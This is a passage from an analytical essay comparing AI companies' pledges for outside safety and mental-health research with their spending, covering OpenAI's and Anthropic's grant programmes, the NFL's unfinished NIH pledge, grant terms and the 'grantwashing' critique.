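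OpenAI promised to notify the winners of its teen grants by 13 November, but did not promise to tell the public. No list seems to have appeared by early December. Three weeks is a short time, since the winners may have to sign a grant agreement before they are paid, and a university's lawyers can take longer than that. A better time to judge is spring 2027, after the grantees' first progress updates are due. If OpenAI still hasn't named anyone by then, this will be the second programme in a row whose grantees it hasn't named.

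OpenAI's $2 million for research on children's safety should be easier to check, because it has a single named recipient.

### The OpenAI Foundation's billion

Pledges by foundations are much larger than the grants above, but little of the money may go to safety research. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 the foundation promised $1 billion in grants over the next year for health and the life sciences, and for easing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. In October 2025 the foundation had already committed $25 billion to similar causes without a time frame, and granting that amount at $1 billion a year would take 25 years.

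The foundation has some record of paying. OpenAI promised $50 million for nonprofits in July 2025 and had awarded $40.5 million to more than 200 of them by December, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). That is 81% in about five months, much faster than the AI Safety Fund. But giving away a billion dollars is a much larger task for an organisation that gave away $7.6 million in all of 2024.

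Two large sets of grants have followed the March pledge. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million. If both count toward the pledged $1 billion, they make up at least 17.5% of it. The second was announced on 1 October, when 52% of the year following the pledge had passed.

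The foundation has until 24 March 2027 and is probably not as far behind as it appears from those figures. They leave out at least one other programme, on Alzheimer's disease, and new funders tend to make more grants late in the year than early. However, the $175 million is the amount awarded, and the foundation may pay some of it out over several years. Its tax returns should eventually show how much it paid out, but if they take as long as the last one, the return for 2026 won't be available until 2028.

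None of that $175 million is for research on AI safety. The health grants pay for work such as collecting data on how the body absorbs new drugs. The community grants support legal aid, local news and the arts, and one recipient, the Nashville Jazz Workshop, plans to make its archive of concerts searchable. These may be excellent uses of money. The foundation doesn't seem to have reserved any particular amount of the $1 billion for studying AI's harms, though a reader who sees that figure in a headline about those harms could easily assume that much of it will go to such research.

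The foundation may yet spend a lot on safety. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, now leads the foundation's work on "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI. Until it announces grants for safety research, that line in the ledger should stay empty, however large the total.

The foundation's ability to give also depends on OpenAI's success. Its stake in the company was worth $130 billion in October 2025, so a 1% fall in the company's value would cost the foundation more than it plans to give away in the year.

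### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund raises the same problem of value, as well as a problem of control. The company is now publicly traded, so its shares have a market price. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered its shares at $83 in November 2026 and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November, a rise of 7%.

Five percent of the company must be worth more than about $6 billion, because investors paid nearly $120 billion for the shares on sale, which were only part of the company. The 7% rise alone would add over $400 million to the fund's holding, twice what Anthropic has pledged for economic research, though the holding could lose as much in a bad week. The sale also created new shares, so if Anthropic set the fund's 5% before the sale, the fund now owns less than 5%.

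The fund's stake could grow. Anthropic says its board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% increase in its value above a baseline. That rule has more than one reading. Suppose Anthropic's value triples:

- If each step is 50% of the baseline, the company passes four steps (at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the baseline), and the fund could hold 13%.
- If each step is 50% more than the one before, the company passes only two (at 1.5 and 2.25 times the baseline), and the fund could hold 9%.
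- If the board decides to add nothing, the fund keeps 5%.

Anthropic owns the fund outright, so putting shares into it would move them from one part of the company to another and would not count as a payment in any of these cases. The disbursement line should stay empty until the fund gives shares or cash to someone outside. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that, as of 21 October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support. A listed company has to publish regular financial reports, so large gifts should be easier to spot from now on.

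The fund might support safety research at a nonprofit, but Anthropic hasn't promised that it will, so outside safety researchers can't count on the money. Anthropic says it keeps safety research inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is for things that fit less well in a business, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people.

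The company also matches its staff's donations of shares. About half of staff take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), and the founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Counting these earlier promises together with the new fund, Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. About three-quarters of that total was therefore promised before the fund existed.

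The 20% combines Anthropic's matching gifts, which the company's other shareholders partly pay for, with donations that founders and engineers make from their own shares. These personal donations are weak evidence of what the company is willing to give up. The total also doesn't show where the money will go or when. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, so the matching programme could well give more to outside safety research than the fund does. To check, someone would have to look for the gifts in the accounts of the charities that receive them.

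### The football league's $30 million

A funder can also start paying a pledge and then stop. In September 2012, the National Football League (NFL), which runs professional American football, promised $30 million for medical research, mainly on brain injuries. Former players were suing the league over concussions at the time. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, was to choose the research, and the money was to pass through a charity that raises private money for the agency.

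The first stages went smoothly. In December 2013, the NIH announced two projects of $6 million each on the lasting effects of head injuries, and six pilot studies totalling a little over $2 million. After 15 months, the ledger would have listed the researchers, their individual awards and a total of about $14 million, or 47% of the pledge. By those measures, the NFL was doing better than most AI companies are today.

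In 2015, the NIH selected a team led by Robert Stern of Boston University, who had criticised the NFL, for a $16 million study of how to detect chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a degenerative brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head, in living people. That December, ESPN reported that the league had refused to pay for the study. The league denied that it had vetoed the grant, and the NIH used its own money instead. In 2016, Democratic staff on a House of Representatives committee concluded that NFL officials had improperly tried to influence the choice of researchers.

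Shortly before the agreement expired in August 2017, ESPN reported that about $16 million was still unspent, more than half of what the league had promised five years earlier.

The NIH was free to choose the researcher, but it couldn't make the league pay for that choice. It would have been in a stronger position if it had received all $30 million in 2012. That is a reason to find out who holds the unspent part of a pledge. The Frontier Model Forum manages the balance of the AI Safety Fund, and Anthropic would own the fund that holds its shares. In both cases the donors, or an association they founded, would still control the money if researchers started producing unwelcome results.

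The NFL kept funding research on head injuries. In September 2016, it announced $100 million for its own programme, including $40 million for medical research. Someone who added up the league's pledges would have concluded that its support was growing, even as it let its arrangement with the NIH run out.

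## Comparing pledges with spending on products

A company can pay every dollar it promised and still have given up very little. A simple ratio shows how little:

> ratio = (pledge ÷ number of years it covers) ÷ the company's spending in the same year

A pledge that covers several years is only comparable with spending over the same period. Comparing all of Nvidia's five-year pledge to British labs with one year of the company's spending would make the pledge look five times too large.

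The choice of denominator matters more. Dividing a pledge by total costs, which cover everything from chips to advertising, shows how much of its money the company is giving up. Research and development (R&D) spending is a better match for a research pledge because both fund research. R&D spending normally includes the company's own safety team. Compute and infrastructure spending covers the chips and data centres that companies use both to train models and to run them for customers. Comparing a pledge with in-house safety spending would show how a company divides its safety money between its own staff and outsiders, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish that figure.

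Headlines often cite losses and future commitments, but both are poor measures of spending to compare a pledge with. Much of an AI company's net loss can come from changes in the value of its financing rather than from spending. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $42 billion in 2025 but an operating loss of only $8.06 billion. Commitments can stretch over decades. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, of which only $69.8 billion is due within a year and some is not due until the 2040s.

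Projections also change quickly. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expected computing bill up to 2030 rose by 43% in five months, though the two figures may not cover the same things. A fixed pledge would have fallen by about 30% as a share of that bill, even if OpenAI's actual spending had not changed.

### What the companies spend

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so its figures come from leaks. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives numbers from its audited accounts. The Financial Times had the same totals, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The 2026 figures are less reliable because they come from documents that OpenAI gave to investors, which *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026)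 summarises from other outlets' reporting.

Anthropic had to file a prospectus before selling shares to the public, and the version it filed in October 2026 included financial results only through June. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company added unaudited third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. Press coverage of the filing has concentrated on compute, so this comparison has to use Anthropic's compute spending as a proxy for its R&D spending.

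| Company and period | Total costs | Closest reported figure to research spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $12.5 billion | R&D, $7.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion | R&D, $19.2 billion |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $20.9 billion, excluding stock pay | None |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $12.6 billion | Compute and infrastructure, $7.3 billion |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.5 billion | Compute and infrastructure, $9.9 billion |

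Where a source gives only revenue and the operating loss, adding them together gives total costs.

### OpenAI's grants in minutes

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion, or about $158,000 a minute. The $2 million it offered for mental health research equals about 13 minutes of spending at that rate, and the $5 million it offered for research on teenagers equals about 32 minutes. Its four pledges on young people and mental health together equal roughly an hour of spending.

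The adjusted loss leaves out the shares that OpenAI gives its employees as pay. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report citing The Wall Street Journal, values these shares at $2.6 billion for the quarter. Including them in the loss shortens the times to 11 and 28 minutes.

But the 13-minute figure is based on a pledge from December 2025 and spending from the following summer. In 2025 OpenAI spent an average of $93 million a day, so the $2 million in mental health grants equalled 31 minutes of spending when OpenAI announced them. The teen grants equalled 32 minutes when they were announced. The second programme is two and a half times the size of the first, but it was no more generous relative to OpenAI's spending, which had grown by about as much in the meantime.

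The mental health programme equals 0.01% of the R&D figure for 2025, or about one dollar in every 9,600. This ratio is easier to compare with other benchmarks.

### Anthropic's grants and the wrong quarter

Anthropic's $5 million for wellbeing evaluations is 0.05% of the $9.863 billion that Sacra reports for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Sacra's figure seems reliable because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year, and the two amounts add up exactly to Sacra's nine-month total.

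Even so, 0.05% overstates the pledge's relative size, because it compares a single programme with only three months of spending. If the fourth quarter costs as much as the third, Anthropic will spend about $28.7 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2026, and the $5 million pledge will equal 0.017% of that. At the third quarter's rate, the company's total costs reach $5 million in about 38 minutes.

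That is close to OpenAI's 32 minutes for the same sum, and the difference is probably not meaningful. Dina notes that Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. If Anthropic records the partners' cut as a cost, its total costs look larger than they would under OpenAI's method.

The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, of which the same $5 million would have been 0.09%. Part of the increase since then came from $5 billion of computing power that Anthropic rented at short notice, which the company says costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. The higher price made the wellbeing programme look less generous. Small differences between ratios are therefore not worth arguing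 about, though a tenfold difference usually is.

### Which pledges to count

The comparison depends heavily on which pledges are counted. Doubling each company's combined costs for the second and third quarters gives an estimated annual total of about $75 billion for OpenAI and $56 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's cash pledges for outside safety and wellbeing research in 2026 come to about $15 million, or 0.02% of its costs. Anthropic's wellbeing grants are 0.009% of its costs, less than half OpenAI's share. If Anthropic's $200 million for economic research, about one day of its spending, is also counted, its share rises to 0.36%, about 18 times OpenAI's.

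Neither answer includes the companies' contribution of up to £200 million to the UK AI Biosecurity Lab. If they split the maximum evenly and it was worth its full face value, counting it would raise OpenAI's ratio about tenfold. A company's rank for generosity can therefore depend on what a model credit is worth, which outsiders don't know.

Anthropic also matches its staff's donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company recorded $2 billion of charges for this in that quarter, 400 times the wellbeing grants. The charges don't involve cash, but if only 1% of the matching gifts went to outside safety research, that 1% would be worth four times the wellbeing grants. Counting only announced grants could miss most of what Anthropic pays for.

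### In-house safety research

The companies' best defence against these tiny percentages is that grants are a small part of their safety work. Most of it happens inside the companies, where researchers have the models, the chips and the colleagues who build the products. This is surely right, but outsiders can't tell how much the companies spend on this internal work.

Zitron's breakdown of OpenAI's accounts has lines for cost of revenue, R&D, sales and marketing, and administration, but no separate line for safety research. The coverage of Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention a safety budget either. The remaining evidence is indirect, and most of it is old.

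Headcount is the easiest measure to find. The Superalignment team had about 25 members, or around 3% of the roughly 770 people OpenAI employed in November 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that around 30 people there had been working on the safety of highly capable AI, and that about 16 were left. Neither number includes the staff who make current products safer, and neither is a good guide to OpenAI's current staffing because the company has grown so much since.

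Published papers can be counted, but the count is a poor measure of spending. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI over two and a half years. One paper may have taken a few weeks of a researcher's time, while another may have used a large share of a data centre. Companies also keep some of their work secret.

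Compute is probably the largest cost, and former staff put the Superalignment team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's compute. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion in R&D costs, which Zitron thinks was mostly for training models. At 1–2% of that amount, compute for a similar team would have cost $106 million to $212 million. Adding a hundred safety researchers at $1 million each, a guess that includes stock and overheads, would bring the total to roughly $200 million to $310 million.

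This guess could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but it suggests that OpenAI spends roughly a hundred times as much on in-house safety research as on the mental health programme, and that this research makes up only 1–2% of its R&D spending. The company has a point that the grants are a misleading measure of its safety work, but its critics also have a point that safety may be a small part of its research.

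In-house research also can't replace independent research on questions whose answers the company might not like, since the company chooses what its staff study and publish. So it makes sense to keep two ratios, one for all safety research and one for the part that outsiders do. OpenAI or Anthropic could settle the first ratio by publishing one number.

Publishing the share of R&D spent on safety would be hard because safety research overlaps with research on making models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it toward the ones they prefer, makes chatbots less likely to produce dangerous material. It also makes them much more useful, and ChatGPT might have failed without it. If a company with a $10 billion R&D budget spent $100 million on safety research with no commercial value and another $900 million on research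 of this mixed kind, it could justify reporting either 1% or 10%.

A company could deal with this by reporting both numbers. It could also keep the same definition every year, so that outsiders could at least see whether the share was rising. The overlap is a good reason to distrust a single percentage from a company that decides what counts. But it does much less to justify publishing nothing, since accountants routinely divide mixed costs.

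### Proposals for a fixed share

Some researchers have proposed a minimum level of spending on AI safety. Bengio and Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, made the most demanding proposal with colleagues in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They also estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

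Matias and Epps favour setting aside 3–5% of AI companies' annual research budgets, an idea they credit to Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who has advised the White House on science. It is modelled on the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA. In 1990, the project's leaders set aside that share of its research budget to study the ethical, legal and social questions that genetics would raise.

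Applied to OpenAI's R&D in 2025, the proposals would have required these amounts:

| Yardstick | Amount | Multiple of the mental health programme |
|---|---|---|
| One third of R&D | $6.4 billion | 3,200 |
| 5% of R&D | $959 million | 480 |
| 3% of R&D | $575 million | 290 |
| All of OpenAI's cash pledges for outside safety and wellbeing research, December 2025 to November 2026 | About $17 million | 9 |
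| Mental health programme | $2 million | 1 |

The 3–5% proposal is a fairer test of the grants than the one-third proposal, because Matias and Epps want the money to go to independent research, while a company's own safety research would count toward the third. OpenAI's pledges over nearly a year total about one thirty-fourth of the 3% figure. If the guess above is roughly right, its in-house safety work would need to be 20 to 30 times larger to reach one-third.

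The one-third figure is an appeal to treat safety as a priority comparable to making models more powerful, and the 3–5% is the share the Human Genome Project chose to set aside. Neither was calculated from how much research society needs. That project spent public money and had no product to sell, so its leaders didn't risk falling behind a competitor by setting some of it aside. An AI company that gave away 5% of its research budget while its rivals gave nothing would be at a disadvantage. This is an argument for making all AI companies pay, by law or by agreement, and it helps explain why voluntary pledges stay so far below these levels.

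The genome project also had a much smaller budget. It cost about $3 billion over 13 years, so even 5% of the total would have been $150 million. OpenAI spends $19 billion a year on research and would have passed that amount in a single year with less than 1% of its R&D spending. Prices have roughly doubled since the project, which narrows the gap, but a percentage that suited the genome project may be too high for a company with a research budget this large.

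These doubts hardly affect the verdict on the grants, because 0.09% is so far below 3%. Someone who thought the right share was a tenth of what Matias and Epps propose would still conclude that OpenAI should give about three times as much as it does.

### What a mental health study costs

A percentage can't show whether a grant is big enough for the research it is meant to fund, so Matias and Epps use a benchmark, the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health, which was $642,918 in 2024. OpenAI's grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, so the largest was less than a sixth of the median and the smallest less than a hundredth.

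The true gap is probably wider. US health agencies usually report the amount awarded for one year, and many of their project grants run for four or five years. If the median is a one-year figure, a typical four-year grant would be worth about $2.6 million, more than OpenAI's entire programme. OpenAI also let universities use the money for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. At a university that adds 55% to the direct cost of research, a $100,000 grant would leave about $65,000 for the study.

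A graduate student and a supervisor can do some of the work OpenAI had in mind for $65,000. Its examples included collecting text in different languages, classifying how models behave in sensitive conversations, and interviewing people about what feels safe when they talk to a chatbot. But the questions that matter most to the families suing OpenAI are which chatbot users become depressed and whether a chatbot makes delusions worse. Answering them would mean following several thousand users for two years and recruiting enough patients with psychosis, which $65,000 wouldn't cover.

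Matias and Epps go too far when they say that underfunded studies "inevitably produce inconclusive results", because a small study can be conclusive if its question is narrow enough. For example, a test of whether ChatGPT recognises slang for self-harm doesn't need thousands of people. Their criticism is much more convincing for questions about how chatbots affect people over time.

It also applies less to later programmes. OpenAI's teen grants go up to $1 million per project, above the annual median, and Anthropic's typical wellbeing grant is between $500,000 and $1.5 million. OpenAI's share of spending barely changed between its two programmes, but the maximum grant rose tenfold, which is a big improvement for a scientist planning a study.

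### What other funders spend

A pledge can be large for the researchers who receive it even if it is tiny for the company. OpenAI's $7.5 million made up about a fifth of The Alignment Project's funding, but the company spent that much every 48 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The whole fund, about $36 million, equaled less than four hours of OpenAI's spending.

Other large sources of money are also small compared with what the companies spend. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to award about $40 million through a single 2025 call for technical safety research. The British government's £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab is one of the biggest public sums of 2026, and OpenAI spends that much in about 14 hours. No one seems to have published a complete total of philanthropic and government funding for AI safety in 2026, but even if it were $1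 billion, OpenAI would spend that much in less than five days.

This comparison supports voluntary funding in one respect, because it shows that a company can noticeably increase the money available to outside researchers at almost no cost to itself. Researchers would be worse off if companies stopped giving because critics ridiculed the percentages. However, a few companies could also easily come to dominate the field's funding, which would give them influence even if they never asked for it.

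The companies could reply, with some justification, that a small field can't absorb much more money. Three percent of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025 would have paid for 16 funds the size of The Alignment Project, but it takes years to train people who can do the research or judge the proposals. Money that arrives too quickly can go to weak projects or raise the salaries of the same few hundred people.

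However, the number of applications suggests that the field could use far more money than it gets. OpenAI's mental health programme drew more than 1,000. If one in ten was good and asked for the maximum, funding them all would have cost $10 million, five times what OpenAI offered. OpenAI knows how many good proposals it turned down, and could make this objection easy to test by publishing the number. The limit on good research can also rise, because a five-year commitment lets a university hire people and train students. A single call that closes after 19 days mostly reaches people who already work on the subject.

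### Effort and effect

Even an accurate ratio would measure only a company's effort, not what its research achieves. A $50 million programme whose papers no one reads can achieve less than a $50,000 study that reveals a serious flaw in a product. A company could also improve its ratio by wasting money on safety research, or by cutting its product research while keeping its grants the same.

The size of a pledge relative to a company's spending still matters as a sign of effort. Companies announce pledges partly to show that they take safety seriously, and the most direct evidence of that is how much the pledge costs them. A pledge equal to half an hour of a company's spending provides almost no such evidence. The company may still care about safety, since it may be spending hundreds of millions on it elsewhere.

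The ratio also leaves out contributions that cost little, such as the usage records that Matias and Epps want OpenAI to open to researchers. A secure system for sharing them might cost a few million dollars, which would barely change any of the percentages above, but the main drawback for OpenAI would be the risk of what researchers might find.

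## Reading the terms of the grants

A company that pays generously can still control the research through the terms of its grants. It might pick the questions and the researchers, see the results before anyone else, or leave awkward findings unpublished. It also decides what data and models to share, and how much to pay toward overhead, the indirect costs of running a university.

The table compares five programmes. A dash means that the funder's announcement or guidance doesn't cover the point.

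| Term | OpenAI, mental health (2025) | OpenAI, teens (2026) | Anthropic, wellbeing (2026) | The Alignment Project | Paris children's charter (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | OpenAI suggests nine topics but allows others | OpenAI lists four priorities | Anthropic funds only tests of how models affect users | The UK AI Security Institute sets priorities but allows other topics | An international research programme |
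| Who selects | OpenAI's internal panel | OpenAI's internal experts and advisers | Anthropic | An independent panel and a selection board; funders may also score | — |
| Who sees results early | — | OpenAI, from early 2027 | — | The institute, through regular reports | — |
| Publication | — | Optional | Compulsory, as open source | Depends on the project and funder | Compulsory, even for negative results |
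| Access | — | — | Models and technical help | Computing power and expert help | — |
| Overhead | Follows the recipient's own policies | At most 10% of the grant | — | 20% of labour costs, or a calculated rate | — |

None of these funders offers researchers a company's records of how people use its products.

The grant agreement should fill many of the gaps, but companies rarely publish it. OpenAI told applicants for the teen grants that winners must accept whatever agreement it attaches. If a winner works at an American public university, a reader can usually request the contract under the state's public-records law, though some states exempt research contracts. The clauses to look for are those that let the company review or delay a paper, or stop paying.

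### Choosing the questions and the winners

OpenAI's *AI and Mental Health Grant Program* (2025) suggested topics such as slang that a model's safeguards might miss and how a chatbot should talk to someone who is grieving. None of its nine examples was about whether regular chatbot use makes people's mental health better or worse. Applicants could propose that question, but OpenAI wanted "clear deliverables (datasets, evals, rubrics)" or practical insights that could inform its safety work. A company might otherwise hire a contractor to make some of the suggested outputs, such as style guidelines and prototype conversations. These could help a lot of users, but they are closer to product development than to an independent check on the product.

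The teen programme is better in this respect, because it directly invites research on how different ways of using AI relate to teenagers' development. One of OpenAI's ten criteria for proposals is whether the findings would be credible even if they reflected badly on AI companies. Another is how well the project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda, which could work against independence. A proposal to repeat one of OpenAI's own studies to check the result might score badly on that second criterion. An internal panel applies all the criteria, and OpenAI hasn't published how much weight each one has.

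OpenAI may also prefer projects that involve ChatGPT. The company benefits by getting research on its own product at a low price, but these studies are also the ones most likely to embarrass it. A preference for studies of rival chatbots would be much more suspicious. The preference for ChatGPT studies would be more valuable if OpenAI also gave the researchers data about ChatGPT that they couldn't get elsewhere.

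Anthropic instead restricts the type of research, and its grants pay only for evaluations. These can show how Claude responds to a user in distress, but not how many such users there are or what happens to them afterwards.

It is reasonable for company staff to help select proposals, because they know which tests they could use. But selection is also the stage where a company can most easily avoid unwelcome research, since outsiders never see the rejected proposals. A sponsor could address the suspicion that it is doing this by giving outsiders a majority on the selection panel, or by publishing the subjects of the proposals it rejected.

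### Early findings and publication

Recipients of OpenAI's teen grants must include early findings, "where appropriate", in their first progress update and send the company a final report later. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but does not require it. So OpenAI should receive a report from every project, but the public may see only some of them.

Suppose the programme funds ten studies, and half reach conclusions that OpenAI would welcome. If researchers publish four of those five and two of the other five, two-thirds of the published studies will favour the company. This could happen without any pressure from OpenAI. Researchers often abandon papers that found no effect, and someone hoping for a second grant may be slow to finish a paper that OpenAI would not welcome.

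Early reporting is useful. If a study finds that ChatGPT misses signs of an eating disorder in 13-year-olds, OpenAI should hear about it at once. The simplest safeguard is a guaranteed right to publish after a short delay. Contracts between universities and companies often give the sponsor 30 to 60 days to check a paper for confidential information.

The strongest publication clause in the table comes from the Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children, which OpenAI signed at the Paris Peace Forum. The French president's office, the Élysée, published it on 10 November 2026 as *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants*, with annexes on organising the research programme and communicating results. OpenAI says that research teams keep control of their conclusions and that the commitment to publish covers negative and inconclusive findings.

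The company's $2 million goes to a research network under a coalition that began in July 2026 at a United Nations meeting on AI. UN News (2026) lists six UN bodies among the coalition's founding members, including the children's agency UNICEF, and 17 countries that had joined by then. A sponsor would find it harder to suppress a result in that setting than in a programme it ran alone. But the money is for shared measurement tools, so a negative result at that stage might be that a questionnaire doesn't work on ten-year-olds, which wouldn't embarrass anyone. The clause will matter more when someone uses the tools to study ChatGPT.

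OpenAI signed the charter nine weeks after it announced the teen grants, in the week it was due to choose the winners. It could have put the charter's publication clause into the winners' agreements. If it didn't, it accepted a rule for an international programme that it had not applied to its own larger one.

Anthropic promises that its grantees will "work fully independently" and requires them to release their work as open source. This gives outsiders an unusually good check, because anyone can run a published test on Claude, even if the score reflects badly on Anthropic. But developers can also train their models on a published test, which would make good scores less informative, so some grantees may want to keep part of their test secret.

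### Paying for overhead

OpenAI's mental health grants followed each recipient's own overhead policies, while its teen grants cap overhead at 10%. On a $1 million grant, that cap leaves at least $900,000 for the study. A university that normally adds 55% to direct costs would expect $495,000 in overhead on that $900,000 but would receive $100,000.

The cap on overhead gives more of OpenAI's money to researchers but leaves their employers to cover the shortfall. A rich university can absorb it, while a poorer one might tell its staff not to apply. Many universities accept low overhead from charities but expect companies to pay the full cost. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets applicants claim overhead of 20% of labour costs with no extra paperwork, or more if they can justify it. For a project whose only other cost is salaries, the 20% rate makes overhead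 a sixth of the grant.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project puts a public body, the UK AI Security Institute, between the companies and the researchers. The institute launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners joined and a further £12 million brought the total to £27 million.

| Type of funder | From the first round's launch or soon after | Joined later |
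|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | UK AI Security Institute, Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Research institutes, philanthropic funders and investors | CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

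The institute's announcement gives the size of OpenAI's contribution, about a fifth of the fund, but not of the other companies'.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of applicants. The average grant is around £450,000. The institute describes how it chose in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Staff called research sponsors reviewed short outlines, then helped the shortlisted teams write full proposals. A separate panel assessed the proposals so that sponsors wouldn't judge work they had helped to shape, and a selection board made the final decisions.

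The companies could still have some role in selecting projects. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and Amazon were already funders at that point, and the guidance does not require them to disclose their scores. OpenAI states that its money did not influence the selection process, and the timetable supports this. Full proposals were due in October 2025 and decisions in November, about three months before OpenAI announced its grant. OpenAI would have had more opportunity to influence a second round.

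Some of the fund's advisers also have ties to AI companies or grantees. The UK AI Security Institute lists Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, among the experts who guide the fund's research focus. Another adviser is Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won a grant. The institute planned to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. It is hard to assemble a group of leading alignment researchers with no such ties, but it would help if the institute published which advisers stepped aside from which decisions.

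Some of the project's terms are weaker than those of the company programmes. Restrictions on publication depend on the funder and the project, so applicants had to ask about them. Recipients own what they invent, but they grant the project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. The contract is between the university and "the funder(s)", so it is worth checking whether a particular grantee signed with the government or a company.

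The project also pays monthly in arrears, after researchers submit reports on their progress. This protects public money, but a small nonprofit must cover its first month's salaries itself unless it persuades the institute to make an exception.

The institute has described three of the winning projects in some detail:

- LawZero is developing Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
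- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One question is what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome of training easier to predict.

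The institute's announcement therefore covers who applied, who won and what some of them plan to do. Findings should take longer, since the institute recommended that projects last between six and 24 months. It had expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. One round with no date for the next is a weak basis for a university to create a permanent job in this field.

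Selection by a public body is still better than selection by an internal panel, and it would be good to see more of it. But none of the three projects above is likely to produce evidence for a lawsuit against a funder. Companies may be more willing to give up control over research into the mathematics of training than over research into suicide. The Paris charter is a harder test of that willingness because it covers harm to children who already use the companies' products.

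### The charge of grantwashing

In December 2025, Matias and Epps made the fullest case that grants like OpenAI's do more harm than good. Part of their argument is that OpenAI's largest mental health grant was a small fraction of the size of a typical public one. Their more important complaint is that the company withholds "records about their systems and how people use their products", a problem that a bigger grant would not fix.

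Such records make rare conversations easier to study. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To find 1,000 of these people through a random survey, a researcher would have to question about 670,000 users, and many of those at risk might not admit it. OpenAI already has software that looks for these conversations, so the company could select a sample quickly, and the records would show what the chatbot replied.

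Matias and Epps also describe how accepting the money can harm scientists. In their own research, bereaved families who blamed a technology company refused to talk to anyone it funded. If a funded scientist later testified as an expert witness, lawyers could attack their independence. A grant as small as $5,000 could therefore weaken a future critic of the company, whether or not the company intended it.

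They argue that the grants mislead other people too. Inconclusive studies add to the doubt about whether a product is dangerous, and other scientists must spend time clearing up the confusion. Worried employees see that their leaders have acted. Politicians conclude that the industry is responsible and ease off on regulation, and journalists quote a lobbyist without investigating further.

Matias and Epps know from experience that some families refuse to cooperate. They offer much less support for the claim that the strategy "works every time". OpenAI's grants, for example, did not stop the lawsuits or the EU's work on children's safety. Matias and Epps are careful about the underlying science, and write that nobody can yet say whether ChatGPT caused particular deaths.

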